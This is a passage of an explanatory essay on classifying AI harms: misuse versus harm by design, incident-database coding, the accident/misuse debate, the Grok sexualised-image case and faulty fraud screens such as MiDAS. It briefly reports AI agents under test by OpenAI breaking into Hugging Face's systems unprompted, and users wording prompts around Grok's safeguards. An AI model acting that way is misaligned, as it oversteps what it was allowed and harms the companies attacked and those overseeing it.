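Some of the schemes define "misuse" differently. For Hoffmann, AI misuse means that the user wants to do harm and the developer does not. If the developer built the system to do that harm, Hoffmann calls it harm by design. For example, a boy might use a "nudify" app, which produces fake nude pictures of real people, to humiliate a classmate. By Hoffmann's definition he has not misused the app, because it is doing what its developer made it for. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition he has, because he used AI unethically.

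Conversely, Hoffmann classifies military targeting systems as harm by design even where the law of armed conflict permits their use, but under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, using them would be misuse only if it was unethical.

The AI Risk Repository (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), puts both lethal autonomous weapons and students' plagiarism under "Malicious actors & misuse". Hoffmann would put the weapons under harm by design, and she leaves out students who cheat on homework because they are not trying to hurt anyone. Two researchers could therefore both report that misuse is rising while counting largely different events.

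For everyday systems, it makes sense to distinguish the user's purpose from the developer's. *Deliberate misuse* is the use of a system to cause harm that its developer did not intend. *Harm by design* is harm from a system that its developer built to cause it. Both are weaponisation in the strict sense, since someone uses a system to harm a target, but they differ in who needs to be stopped. Snapchat presumably does not want stalkers on its map and may help keep them out, whereas the maker of a nudify app will not help prevent the use it sells the app for.

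### Sorting real incidents

Hoffmann derived her six mechanisms from patterns in more than 200 cases that CSET's researchers had studied from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harms and near misses. Those cases weren't a random sample, and the database had since grown by more than half, so she tested the mechanisms on a new random sample of 200.

AI failure was the most common mechanism, playing a part in 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders usually cannot see which model a system runs on. A fraudster who phones a woman in her grandson's cloned voice may have misused a legitimate company's product or bought a tool made for fraud. Her loss is the same either way, but the distinction determines whether the developer is complicit or might help prevent such fraud.

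Hoffmann concludes that most incidents arise from unintentional mechanisms. The 48 unresolved cases do not affect this conclusion, since they all fall on the intentional side. The conclusion depends more on her rule for cases between harm by design and integration harm, where a developer or deployer overlooked a likely harm or recklessly disregarded an obvious one. Judging these cases properly required knowing how the organisation made its decisions. She usually could not find this out, so she counted the harm as unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. The rule is reasonable for someone who does not want to accuse people of malice on thin evidence, but it makes harm caused by an organisation that keeps its deliberations secret more likely to be counted as unintentional.

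The source of the data probably creates a bias in the opposite direction. The database depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories. Hoffmann suspects that it overrepresents misuse, especially of generative AI, and underrepresents integration harm. A faked video of a politician is more likely to make the news than a waitress whose shifts keep changing. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so we cannot assume that they cancel out.

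Structural harm hardly appears in such counts, but this is not evidence that it is rare. CSET's method requires a direct link between what an AI system did and the harm that followed, and incident databases record events, not gradual changes. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) notes that harms which build up over months or years are unlikely to appear in its own data.

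Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI and traced most of them to the way people used the systems. Malicious use was much more prominent than in earlier studies of AI in general. This need not conflict with Hoffmann's result, since an image generator is easier to use against someone than a benefit-screening system, which only the agency's staff can operate.

Their results also depend heavily on the coders' choices. When a report did not say whether anyone had been harmed, the coders assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot convinced someone to have their dog put down. The coders treated the decision as wrong and the owner as seriously harmed, although the dog may have been dying anyway.

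#### Risks that people write about

Slattery and colleagues' repository instead collects risks that other documents describe, whether or not the harm has ever happened. In the 2025 version, which had 1,612 risks from 65 taxonomies, 34% were intentional and 35% unintentional. The other 31% came from documents that did not clearly specify intent. The repository has since grown to 1,725 risks from 74 taxonomies and frameworks (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026, *The AI risk repository*), so these shares may have shifted.

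The figures measure what experts write about, so they don't show that people intend about half of the harm AI does. Publishing a long list of possible crimes would raise the intentional share even if none of those crimes took place.

The repository also uses "intentional" in an unusually wide sense. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, a risk is intentional if it is due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal". The outcome does not have to be one that anybody wanted. HMRC's pilot of its Child Benefit checks had flagged many eligible families, so HMRC had good reason to expect that it would later stop some payments to families who were entitled to them. By the repository's definition those suspensions look intentional. By Hoffmann's rule they would be unintentional, since HMRC did not want to take money from eligible parents. (HMRC used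 data matching and not a learned model, but the same disagreement would arise if it had used one.)

This matters more now that researchers apply the repository's categories to real events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that an incident tracker uses a scheme designed for risks. *RiskNet* (2026), a large dataset of incidents from the news, labels every case either intentional or unintentional. A coder who cannot tell which label applies still has to pick one, and that guess will look as reliable as every other label in the finished dataset.

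#### Whether coders agree

Coders may also disagree with each other. Researchers usually measure agreement with a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and by convention they want at least 0.8. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, checked agreement on 150 of them. Its coders agreed acceptably about what kind of harm had occurred but only moderately about how the system had failed, so the paper treats its findings about the causes of failure as provisional.

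Other results are mixed. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three people labelled five incidents with a new taxonomy of AI security incidents. Their agreement averaged 0.71, and they disagreed most about the harm, perhaps because two of them had much less background in harms than the third. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) also names variation between annotators as a challenge for CSET's earlier taxonomy of AI harms.

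*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 9,001 incidents. Labels from two models matched closely on the type of risk (scores of 0.88 to 0.90), but less reliably on who had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). Both models come from the same company, so they may make some of the same mistakes, although the main model's labels also matched a human coder's well.

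It can be unclear even who deployed a system. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of Meta's AI systems as the system's deployers. Someone relying on that label would conclude that a deployer had meant to do harm, when outsiders had attacked Meta's system.

None of these scores measures agreement about intent. Intent is probably harder to judge than the type of harm, because a reporter can usually find out what happened to a victim but not what an official was thinking.

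### Does "accident" let people off?

The AI researcher David Krueger thinks that the two older categories, accident and misuse, do damage even when people apply them consistently. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he discusses existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and expects such a disaster to come from reckless or negligent deployment. He argues that calling this an accident makes it sound unpredictable and absolves people who should have known better. Calling it misuse suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. Many people would, however, accept some risk to everyone else for a large personal benefit, and neither word describes what they do.

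His argument also applies to smaller harms. HMRC knew the limits of its travel data, yet it stopped families' payments before checking payroll records. Nobody acted maliciously, but it would be generous to call the result an "accident".

Several people who replied to Krueger understand the word "accident" differently. John Wentworth associates accidents with painfully obvious risks that nobody dealt with, as in many industrial disasters. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thinks "structural" sounds more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only need to be more careful, when they also have incentives to be careless.

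Olivier Coutu, by contrast, understands the word "accident" much as Krueger does. He wrote that people who work on road safety are giving up the word, and compared it to the excuse of a child who carelessly breaks a vase and wants to escape blame. Steven Byrnes replied that the parents will probably tell the child to be more careful, which accepts that it was an accident and still assigns blame. He also mentioned the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant, which blamed many people.

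One commenter proposed settling this with a harsher word, "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that a researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" might think he doesn't feel reckless at work and conclude that the warning was for somebody else. That seems right. An official following a procedure, even a bad one, rarely feels reckless either.

Much of this exchange is about connotations, and the evidence is mostly a few examples of how people talk. But Krueger later clarified that he objects less to either word than to using the two as a dichotomy, and the critics' reply to that objection is weaker. Byrnes agreed that "accident vs misuse" is a poor dichotomy for existential risk, but still defended a distinction between outcomes that a system's designers intended and outcomes they never wanted. Seb Farquhar read Krueger as describing events between accident and misuse, which nobody intends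 but which happen through negligence.

The simplest fix is to ask separately whether anyone wanted the harm and whether anyone should have prevented it, which the old split treats as one question. *Accident* can then mean harm from a system behaving in a way its developer and deployer did not intend, without implying that they are blameless. Hoffmann accepts something similar when she calls intent a spectrum and suggests that future work divide it more finely, as the law does with degrees of fault.

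Harm caused by AI systems that act on their own is even harder to classify. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had ordered the break-in, so it was not misuse in Hoffmann's sense. "Accident" is an odd word for something the agents carried out step by step. "Misalignment" fits better, but it leaves open whether OpenAI should have foreseen the break-in.

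## Deliberate misuse of everyday systems

Deliberate misuse should be easier to classify than the break-in at Hugging Face, because there is always a person behind it. It has three conditions:

1. Someone wants a person or group harmed.
2. They use the system as the means.
3. In doing so, they depart from the purpose its developer had for it.

A student's use of a chatbot to write his essay fails the first condition. A stalker's use of a music app on the way to his victim's house fails the second. The boy's use of the nudify app fails only the third, so it counts as harm by design.

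A person can meet the first condition without wanting others to suffer for its own sake; otherwise, hardly anyone would be guilty of misuse. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice may bear the grandmother no ill will and only want her money. But losing the money is the harm, so he wants the harm even if he wouldn't describe it that way. The same is true of a man who posts a fake nude of a colleague as a joke.

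### False reports and empty searches

Some people misuse a system from outside, by changing what goes into it. Social media platforms receive far more posts than their staff can read, so they ask users to report bad ones, and some automatically remove a post once enough people have reported it. The number of reports is then a proxy for rule-breaking, and a reasonable one as long as people report independently. Suppose that one viewer in a thousand wrongly reports a harmless video, a thousand people watch it, and the platform removes it at 20 reports. On average it will get one report, and it will practically never get 20 by chance. But if 20 people in a group chat agree to report it, the platform will count their reports as if they were independent and remove the video.

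Hoffmann describes right-wing trolls misusing TikTok's report button against influencers from minority groups. Winning an appeal did not fully repair the damage, because penalties grew with the number of flags even when reviewers found that a video had broken no rule. The penalties could end in deletion of the account. Someone reporting a real threat, or a viewer who honestly misunderstood a video, might press the same button without misusing it.

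TikTok could have a person check each post before removing it, but real threats would then stay up longer. Ignoring rejected flags when setting penalties looks like an improvement with fewer drawbacks, since it would not disadvantage honest reporters.

Search engines are vulnerable in a different way because they rank whatever matches a query, however few matches there are. A page that would compete with thousands of genuine pages for a common phrase may have no competition for a phrase with no genuine results, known as a *data void*. Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", a product that does not exist, and Google's image search put the ovens at the top of the results for that phrase. Few people would search for that phrase unprompted, so much of the harm probably came from people telling each other to look.

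A shop does much the same thing when it invents a name for a new chair and ranks first in searches for that name, and few people object. Google could refuse to show results when very few pages match, but then people looking up a rare disease or a small village might find nothing.

### Abusive partners

An abusive partner may not need any technical skill to misuse an account, because he knows the password or set up the account himself. Security engineers tend to imagine a skilled stranger instead. *"A Stalker's Paradise"* (Freed et al., 2018), a study based on survivors and the professionals who help them, described an attacker who uses the same screens and menus as everyone else, and whose logins look legitimate because he is a legitimate user.

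*Human HARMS*, by Turk, Talas and Hutchings, offers designers a way to think about people who deliberately misuse a system. It is a form of threat modelling, which Diehm recommended to designers, and covers harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. In a shared home, someone could use a smart speaker to wake his partner at night, or change her calendar so that she misses appointments and begins to doubt her memory. STRIDE, a checklist widely used by security engineers, has no category for harassment, so a team that relied on it alone could judge the speaker secure despite these risks.

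Such misuse is hard to block because the same action can be innocent. Families buy shared calendars so that they can change each other's appointments. Whether a change is abusive depends on the relationship, which the software does not record.

Standard security measures against an intruder can also be dangerous here. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, point out that changing a password or disabling a tracker may alert the abuser, destroy evidence or provoke him. Ordinary security advice probably doesn't mention these risks. They drew 2,797 questions from posts on a Reddit forum about stalking and looked at the help available from Google, Reddit and five chatbots, two of them built for survivors. In the sample they checked by hand for accuracy, 17.3% of web pages, 13.3% of Reddit threads and 19.6% of chatbot responses contained damaging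 guidance, though the forum's members may not be typical victims.

Chatbots can also help abusers. In *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026) asked six chatbots for messages justifying digital abuse, such as tracking someone without consent. Most of them rarely refused. The two that usually did were more likely to comply when the target was a wife or girlfriend than when she was a stranger. The study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and it tested models from December 2025, so the rates are probably out of date. If the pattern persists, the safeguards are weaker when the target is a partner, whom an abuser can reach more easily than a stranger.

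### When the owner changes the purpose

Suppose a town installs cameras that read number plates and tells residents they are for finding stolen cars. A police officer who uses them to follow his ex-wife is plainly misusing them. If the police chief starts using them to identify people who attend protests, it is less clear that this is misuse, because the chief is in charge of the cameras.

People call this sort of change *function creep*. *The Concept of Function Creep*, by the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021), defines it as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that transforms it imperceptibly and is therefore open to challenge. Organisations often find good new uses for old data, but creep is objectionable on this definition because the system turns into something else without people having had much chance to object.

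NarxCare, an American tool for doctors and pharmacists, is a possible example. It uses prescription records to score each patient's risk of misusing opioids or overdosing. Its provider says the score should inform care decisions, not automate them. But many states require doctors to consult the tool before prescribing controlled drugs, and in some states the police can get the data without a warrant and use it to prosecute doctors and patients. According to Hoffmann, prescribers who fear losing their licences now rely heavily on the scores and prescribe less, even to people who need the drugs. Some patients with chronic pain struggle to get their medication.

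Using prescription records to prosecute doctors is hard to call deliberate misuse. The prosecutor wants a conviction and uses the data to get it, but the law allows this, and nobody wanted patients in pain to suffer. Someone who thinks the records always existed partly to catch illegal prescribing would also deny that this is function creep.

The case also shows a weakness in the third condition. If the developer's purpose is whatever the developer currently says it is, an agency that built its own system, as DWP did, could never count as misusing it.

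A better test for owners is the purpose they gave the people whose data they collected. By this test, a chief who secretly tracks protesters to punish them misuses the cameras, whatever he has written in the manual. A chief who only wants to estimate the size of the crowd is guilty of function creep, but not deliberate misuse, because he isn't trying to harm anyone. The test is weaker when the stated purpose is vague. If the town had said that the cameras were for "public safety", the chief could claim that almost anything was covered.

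### The Grok images

The best-known recent case involved both a system's users and its owner. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and available within X, his social network. In late December 2025, according to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*, X introduced a feature that let users edit pictures on the platform, including those posted by other people. Users soon used it to make sexualised images of real women and children.

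The most quoted count comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over 11 days and used AI to help class 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling this up gives about 3 million. CCDH counted any picture of someone in revealing clothing, including swimwear, as The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* explains. CCDH did not examine the original photos or the prompts, or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. The 3 million therefore include some pictures that people made of themselves, so the figure is not a count of victims.

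CCDH also estimated that 23,000 of the images showed children (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes "at least" 23,000, but the figure is an estimate, not a minimum. By back-calculation, it rests on about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

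In another study, the research group AI Forensics looked at 50,000 posts mentioning Grok. The group found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. The two groups used different definitions, but both found that more than half of the images were of this kind.

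These studies counted images, not the users who requested them, so they don't show whether a small group of enthusiasts made most of them. The evidence about targets is better. AI Forensics identified public figures in only 6% of images, although its software may have missed less famous ones. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that about 75% of requests for fake nudes on the anonymous forum 4chan targeted people who were not celebrities, and concluded that users mostly target people they know.

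#### What the company and the regulators did

Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that in early January, X's safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. X limited the image feature to paying users on 8–9 January and restricted it further on 14 January. The separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images.

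The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation on 15 January and concluded in June that X and xAI had broken privacy law. It found that they had no valid consent to use people's personal information to create deepfakes, and that this use was inappropriate. X disagreed, saying it had taken all reasonable steps to reduce the risk of misuse. During the investigation, xAI added safeguards and began searching for deepfakes to take down. But it refused to suspend its image generator pending proof that the safeguards worked, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. It agreed instead to quarterly reports and independent audits. The commissioner has no power to fine the company or order it to do more.

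Other regulators have moved more slowly. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a case in January and in October narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, without having found a breach, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The case covers only the social network because Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced under EU law mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

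### How much of the harm is the user's?

X's warning in January blamed users. Someone who uses Grok to digitally undress a classmate certainly deserves blame, but that doesn't necessarily make the company less responsible. If a landlord leaves the front door of a block of flats unlocked and a burglar robs a tenant, the burglar is wholly guilty, but the landlord still bears some responsibility.

The company's best defence, that users set out to defeat its safeguards, covers only some of the reported cases. According to Mondaq, some users did word their prompts to get around the safeguards. But Reuters reported that Grok still produced sexualised images when users said outright that the subjects had not consented, and those users were hardly tricking anyone. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, does not say when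 the tests took place.

The abuse was also predictable. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) cites a May 2025 report by the news site 404 Media that Grok would remove women's clothes in public on X. X introduced its editing feature seven months after that report. xAI launched Grok's image generator in July 2025 but did not finish assessing its privacy risks until March 2026, according to Mondaq's *What The OPC's Grok Decision Means For Your Organization*.

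Many of the images would presumably not exist without Grok, although some of these users would have found another way to get them. On 4chan, people who wanted a fake nude had to find the forum, ask, and wait for a stranger, and they got a response only about 23% of the time. Grok generated the images on request, on the same network where the victim had posted her photo.

Some images departed from the developer's purpose more clearly than others. Musk initially reposted generated pictures of people in bikinis, including himself and Bill Gates, and xAI has marketed Grok as more permissive than its rivals. Someone who put a politician in a bikini that week was using the feature much as its owner had in public. Nothing similar suggests that xAI wanted sexual images of children, so those are clear cases of deliberate misuse, made easier by a careless launch. The humiliating pictures of adult women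 fall between these cases. Vergnolle goes further and says that the company removed its guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, "edginess" and market value. If she is right about the motive, the company looks reckless, but this isn't harm by design unless it wanted the women humiliated.

The Canadian finding of a breach did not depend on whether anyone intended a harmful use. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, takes it to mean that organisations may remain accountable for foreseeable misuse, an idea that also appears in EU law as "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Holding them accountable seems fair where the abuse is obvious and the developer can easily prevent most of it. It would be much less fair to the maker of the shared calendar, who may know that some husbands will abuse it but has no good way to tell which.

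### What it costs to restrict a system

Hoffmann describes a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". A model usually lacks the context to recognise malicious intent, so a guardrail that stops it from writing fraudulent emails will probably block some honest ones too. She argues that, at present, a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful.

How much a restriction affects honest users varies a lot between systems. If X blocked all edits that put real people in revealing clothes, it would inconvenience a swimwear shop and a woman touching up her own holiday photos, but this harm would be small compared with what the block would prevent. Limiting the feature to subscribers was a worse solution because it excluded honest users who didn't pay and still let abusers subscribe, though payment details may make those abusers easier to trace.

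Restrictions on advice can have greater drawbacks. Tabassum and colleagues found 2,797 questions from victims and 242 that seemed to come from people with abusive intent. At that ratio, a chatbot that refused to discuss tracking or account access at all would turn away more than eleven victims' questions for every abuser's. The ratio may be quite different on a general chatbot, since these questions come from a forum where victims look for help.

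Restrictions also push some people elsewhere. After the United States passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, posts on one forum's adult request board rose, according to *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026). In a sample of those posts, 86.1% asked for sexual images of this kind. The study counted requests, not finished images, and publicity about the law may have drawn people to the board. Still, the results suggest that determined users will look for a substitute when one route closes. Restrictions probably do more to stop casual users, who might try a button under a colleague's photo but wouldn't seek out a forum.

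## Systems that get their task wrong

A fraud screen can lead to false accusations against thousands of people even if nobody misuses it. Sometimes the cause is bad data or a bad rule. But if fraud is rare, most of the people flagged by even a fairly accurate screen will be innocent.

### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Suppose an agency screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its screen catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It therefore flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims and 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones, so about 85% of the 5,850 flagged claims are honest.

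The result is surprising because 5% sounds small, but it is 5% of a very large group. The share of all claims that are fraudulent is the *base rate*. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the share of fraud that the screen catches and *f* the share of honest claims that it wrongly flags, then:

$$\text{innocent share of flagged claims} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + cb}$$

If fraud were ten times as common, the same screen would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 4,500 honest ones, so only a third of the flagged claims would be honest. If a supplier tested the screen on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, only about 5% of the flagged claims would be honest. At the original fraud rate of 1%, the supplier could also truthfully call the screen 95% accurate, since it sorts 94,950 of the 100,000 claims correctly, but a screen that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

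The screen still helps an agency decide where to send its inspectors, because a flagged claim is about 15 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. But an agency that treated a flag as proof of fraud would be wrong most of the time.

Raising the threshold reduces false accusations but lets more fraud through. The figures below are invented to show the pattern, and the second row shows the original screen.

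| Threshold | Fraud caught | Honest claims flagged | Innocent share of flagged claims | Fraud missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 14,850 | 94% | 30 |
| Original | 900 | 4,950 | 85% | 100 |
| High | 600 | 990 | 62% | 400 |
| Very high | 300 | 99 | 25% | 700 |

The best row depends on what the agency does after it flags someone. If it stops their payments, even the bottom row is hard to defend, because a quarter of the people who lose their payments have done nothing wrong.

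People who use a system may not know that anyone chose a threshold. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union tested Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition product, by comparing members of Congress with a database of mugshots. At the default threshold, the test produced 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should use a threshold of 95% or 99%. But it had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police client said it did not know it had to change the default.

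### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated fraud flags from its computer system, MiDAS (the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System), as proof. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether recipients had committed fraud. Between late 2013 and mid-2015 it flagged 53,633 cases of fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The computer alone decided more than 20,000 of them. The state reviewed some of the cases and found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong.

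That figure is the share of accusations that were wrong, so it corresponds to the 85% in the example above, not the 5%. It doesn't show how many honest claimants MiDAS never accused.

A low base rate probably isn't the main explanation for the errors either. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press point to a fault in importing data into the $47 million system, which meant the agency often accused people without all the information it needed, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency had also averaged people's quarterly wages, which it named as a reason for 72% of the reversals in a later batch of cases (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017)).

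Averaging income can make an honest person look like a cheat. Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first six weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses his job and claims benefit. Spread evenly over the quarter, his wages come to $500 a week, including the weeks when he had no work, so he looks like someone hiding a job. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar average. Moving a threshold would not help the cook, because the error is in the figure the agency compares with his claim.

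Innocent people received fines of tens of thousands of dollars. A state audit found that the agency needed to explain its accusations more clearly to the people it accused, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Brian Russell, a father of two whom Raji and colleagues mention, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. The agency stopped using the computer alone to decide fraud cases in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The agency later began replacing MiDAS with a $78 million system, according to a letter from its director to the state's auditors (Dale, 2023).

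### The assumption that systems work

Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate AI pay too little attention to cases like this because they assume that systems already in use work. They find this assumption among both critics and promoters of AI. Fairness researchers often ask how much accuracy an agency must give up to treat groups equally, which assumes the system was accurate to begin with. Auditors of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely whether it can pick good employees. Telling a rejected applicant how to improve her score helps her only if the score measures what it is supposed to measure.

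They therefore want people to ask whether a system works before weighing its benefits against its harms. If it doesn't work, they think the decision is much simpler, because the product should not be on the market.

To show that the assumption is often false, they collected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a technology's failure had reportedly caused harm, and sorted the failures into four groups:

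- **Impossible tasks.** Nobody can detect "criminality" in a face, because the two have no plausible connection.
- **Engineering failures.** Idaho built a formula to limit disabled people's Medicaid assistance, but had to throw out two-thirds of its records first because of errors and data that made no sense.
- **Failures after deployment.** Police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches.
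- **Failures of communication.** Amazon's claims about Rekognition belong here.

These cases show that dysfunctional systems reach the market and hurt people, but they cannot show how common such systems are, because the study selected only cases in which something had gone wrong. Estimating how common they are would also require counting the systems that worked.

The argument is also more convincing for some systems than for others. Software that supposedly identifies criminals by their faces has no benefits to weigh. But the screen in the calculation above catches nine frauds in ten, while most of the people it flags are innocent. It works for choosing files to inspect, but not for deciding whose money to stop. Raji and colleagues accept that functionality is hard to define, and judging systems like this one still requires the weighing of harms and benefits that they hoped to postpone.

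Part of the paper is out of date. In 2022 it argued that fear of losing control of AI was extremely premature, because that fear assumed the industry could build systems capable of carrying out any clearly stated goal. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and Grok's users have made sexualised images of strangers with a feature that worked. But governments still buy screening systems that nobody has tested properly, so it is still worth asking first whether a system works.

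The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reprints a taxonomy of functionality problems and warns that some of them may appear only in realistic use. A good test result before launch is therefore weak evidence that a general-purpose system can do its actual job.

### What a human reviewer adds

Suppose an inspector reviews all 5,850 flagged claims in the original example and judges 90% of both the honest and the fraudulent ones correctly. She confirms 810 frauds and makes 495 false accusations, so the share of accused people who are innocent falls from 85% to 38%. If she is busy and accepts the computer's judgement in half of the cases, but reviews the rest as accurately as before, she confirms 855 frauds and makes about 2,720 false accusations. The innocent share is then 76%, although the agency can still say, as in the first case, that a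 person made the decision.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and too little on evidence against it. Some of it is ordinary laziness, but a reviewer may also feel unqualified to disagree. Raji and colleagues report that when disabled people in Idaho appealed against cuts to their assistance, the officials hearing the appeals said it was "beyond my authority and my expertise" to question the result.

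Michigan's records allow a rough comparison between the cases the computer decided alone and about 28,000 others in which staff had some involvement. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases involving staff and overturned 6,872, or 47.5%. That is much lower than the 93% for computer-only cases, although the two groups may have differed in other ways, and it is still far too high. The staff may have deferred to the computer, but most of the reversals involved averaged wages, and someone who sees only the average cannot tell that the cook was out of work. To catch this kind of error, a reviewer needs different information from the computer's, such as the employer's weekly payroll.

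#### The English tests

In February 2014 the BBC's *Panorama* programme showed organised cheating at two centres where people took English tests for British visas. Fluent speakers sat the speaking test in place of the candidates. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind the test, then ran voice recognition software on its recordings from 2011 to 2014 to find voices that appeared under more than one name. The software flagged 58,464 of 66,471 tests, or 88%. Two trained listeners checked each flag independently. They confirmed 58% of the flags and had at least some doubt about the other 42%, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

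The listeners sometimes disagreed with the software, but their doubts rarely cleared anyone. ETS looked at the overall pattern at each test centre, reclassified some results, and declared 58% of the British tests "invalid" and 39% "questionable". It cleared only 2,222 outright. The widely quoted figure of 97% is the total of invalid and questionable tests after the human checks, though people often quote it as the share that the software flagged. The Home Office revoked the visas of people with invalid results where it could confirm their identities. Those with questionable results had to retake a test and attend an interview if they wanted to extend their visas.

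Nobody knows how many of the 33,663 invalid results were mistakes. An expert for the National Union of Students thought the software could have been wrong in up to 20% of cases and the listeners in up to 30%. The Home Office's expert put the share of people wrongly identified at well under 1%. He started from an error rate of 2% in a pilot on a similar exam, and reasoned that listeners strict enough to reject 42% of the matches would have removed most of the errors.

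If the software was wrong only 2% of the time, the listeners must have doubted many correct matches. If their doubts were justified, the software performed much worse than in the pilot. Neither expert knew which software ETS had used or how well the listeners performed. ETS could have checked the listeners by mixing in recordings of people who had definitely sat their own exams and counting how many the listeners confirmed, but it used no pilot or control group for this test.

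Cheating was evidently common at some centres. Of the invalid tests, 92% had scores that indicated fluent English, and courts had convicted 25 organised criminals by 2019. This supports the Home Office's case, because when many people are guilty, even a mediocre method of detecting cheating can be right about most of those it flags. But even a 5% error rate among the invalid results would mean nearly 1,700 mistakes.

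Officials lacked the expertise to find those mistakes. None of the five civil servants who visited ETS to learn about its process had expertise in voice recognition, and the Home Office revoked visas for two years before it commissioned its own expert. The courts criticised its witnesses' lack of expertise but held that its evidence was just enough to put the burden on individuals to show their innocence. That could be nearly impossible. One student had bank records placing him in London on a day when, according to the Home Office's letter, he was taking a test in Leicester. Officials told him that this proved nothing, since someone else could have sat the test for him.

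By March 2019 at least 11,000 people who had taken the test had left the country, some perhaps for unrelated reasons. People had won about 3,600 appeals, but usually on human rights grounds, so the figure doesn't show how many were innocent. The Home Office analysed the first 385 appeals it lost. In 17% of them the person had proved their innocence, and in another 57% the cheating was not proven.

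#### The crisp bag

A human check can also work without protecting anyone. Baltimore County's schools use an Omnilert system to search camera footage for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the system flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School, as possibly armed. He was waiting for a lift after football practice and had a bag of Doritos with him.

The first person to see the image worked for Omnilert. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that, according to a lawsuit Allen and three other students filed in November 2026, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90% and the company's monitoring team approved it before passing it on. Fifteen people then received it, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to The Baltimore Banner.

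The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) covers the next 19 minutes:

- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert's alert went out.
- **7:05–7:06 p.m.** The school system's director of safety, a safety manager and a police officer who worked with schools reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
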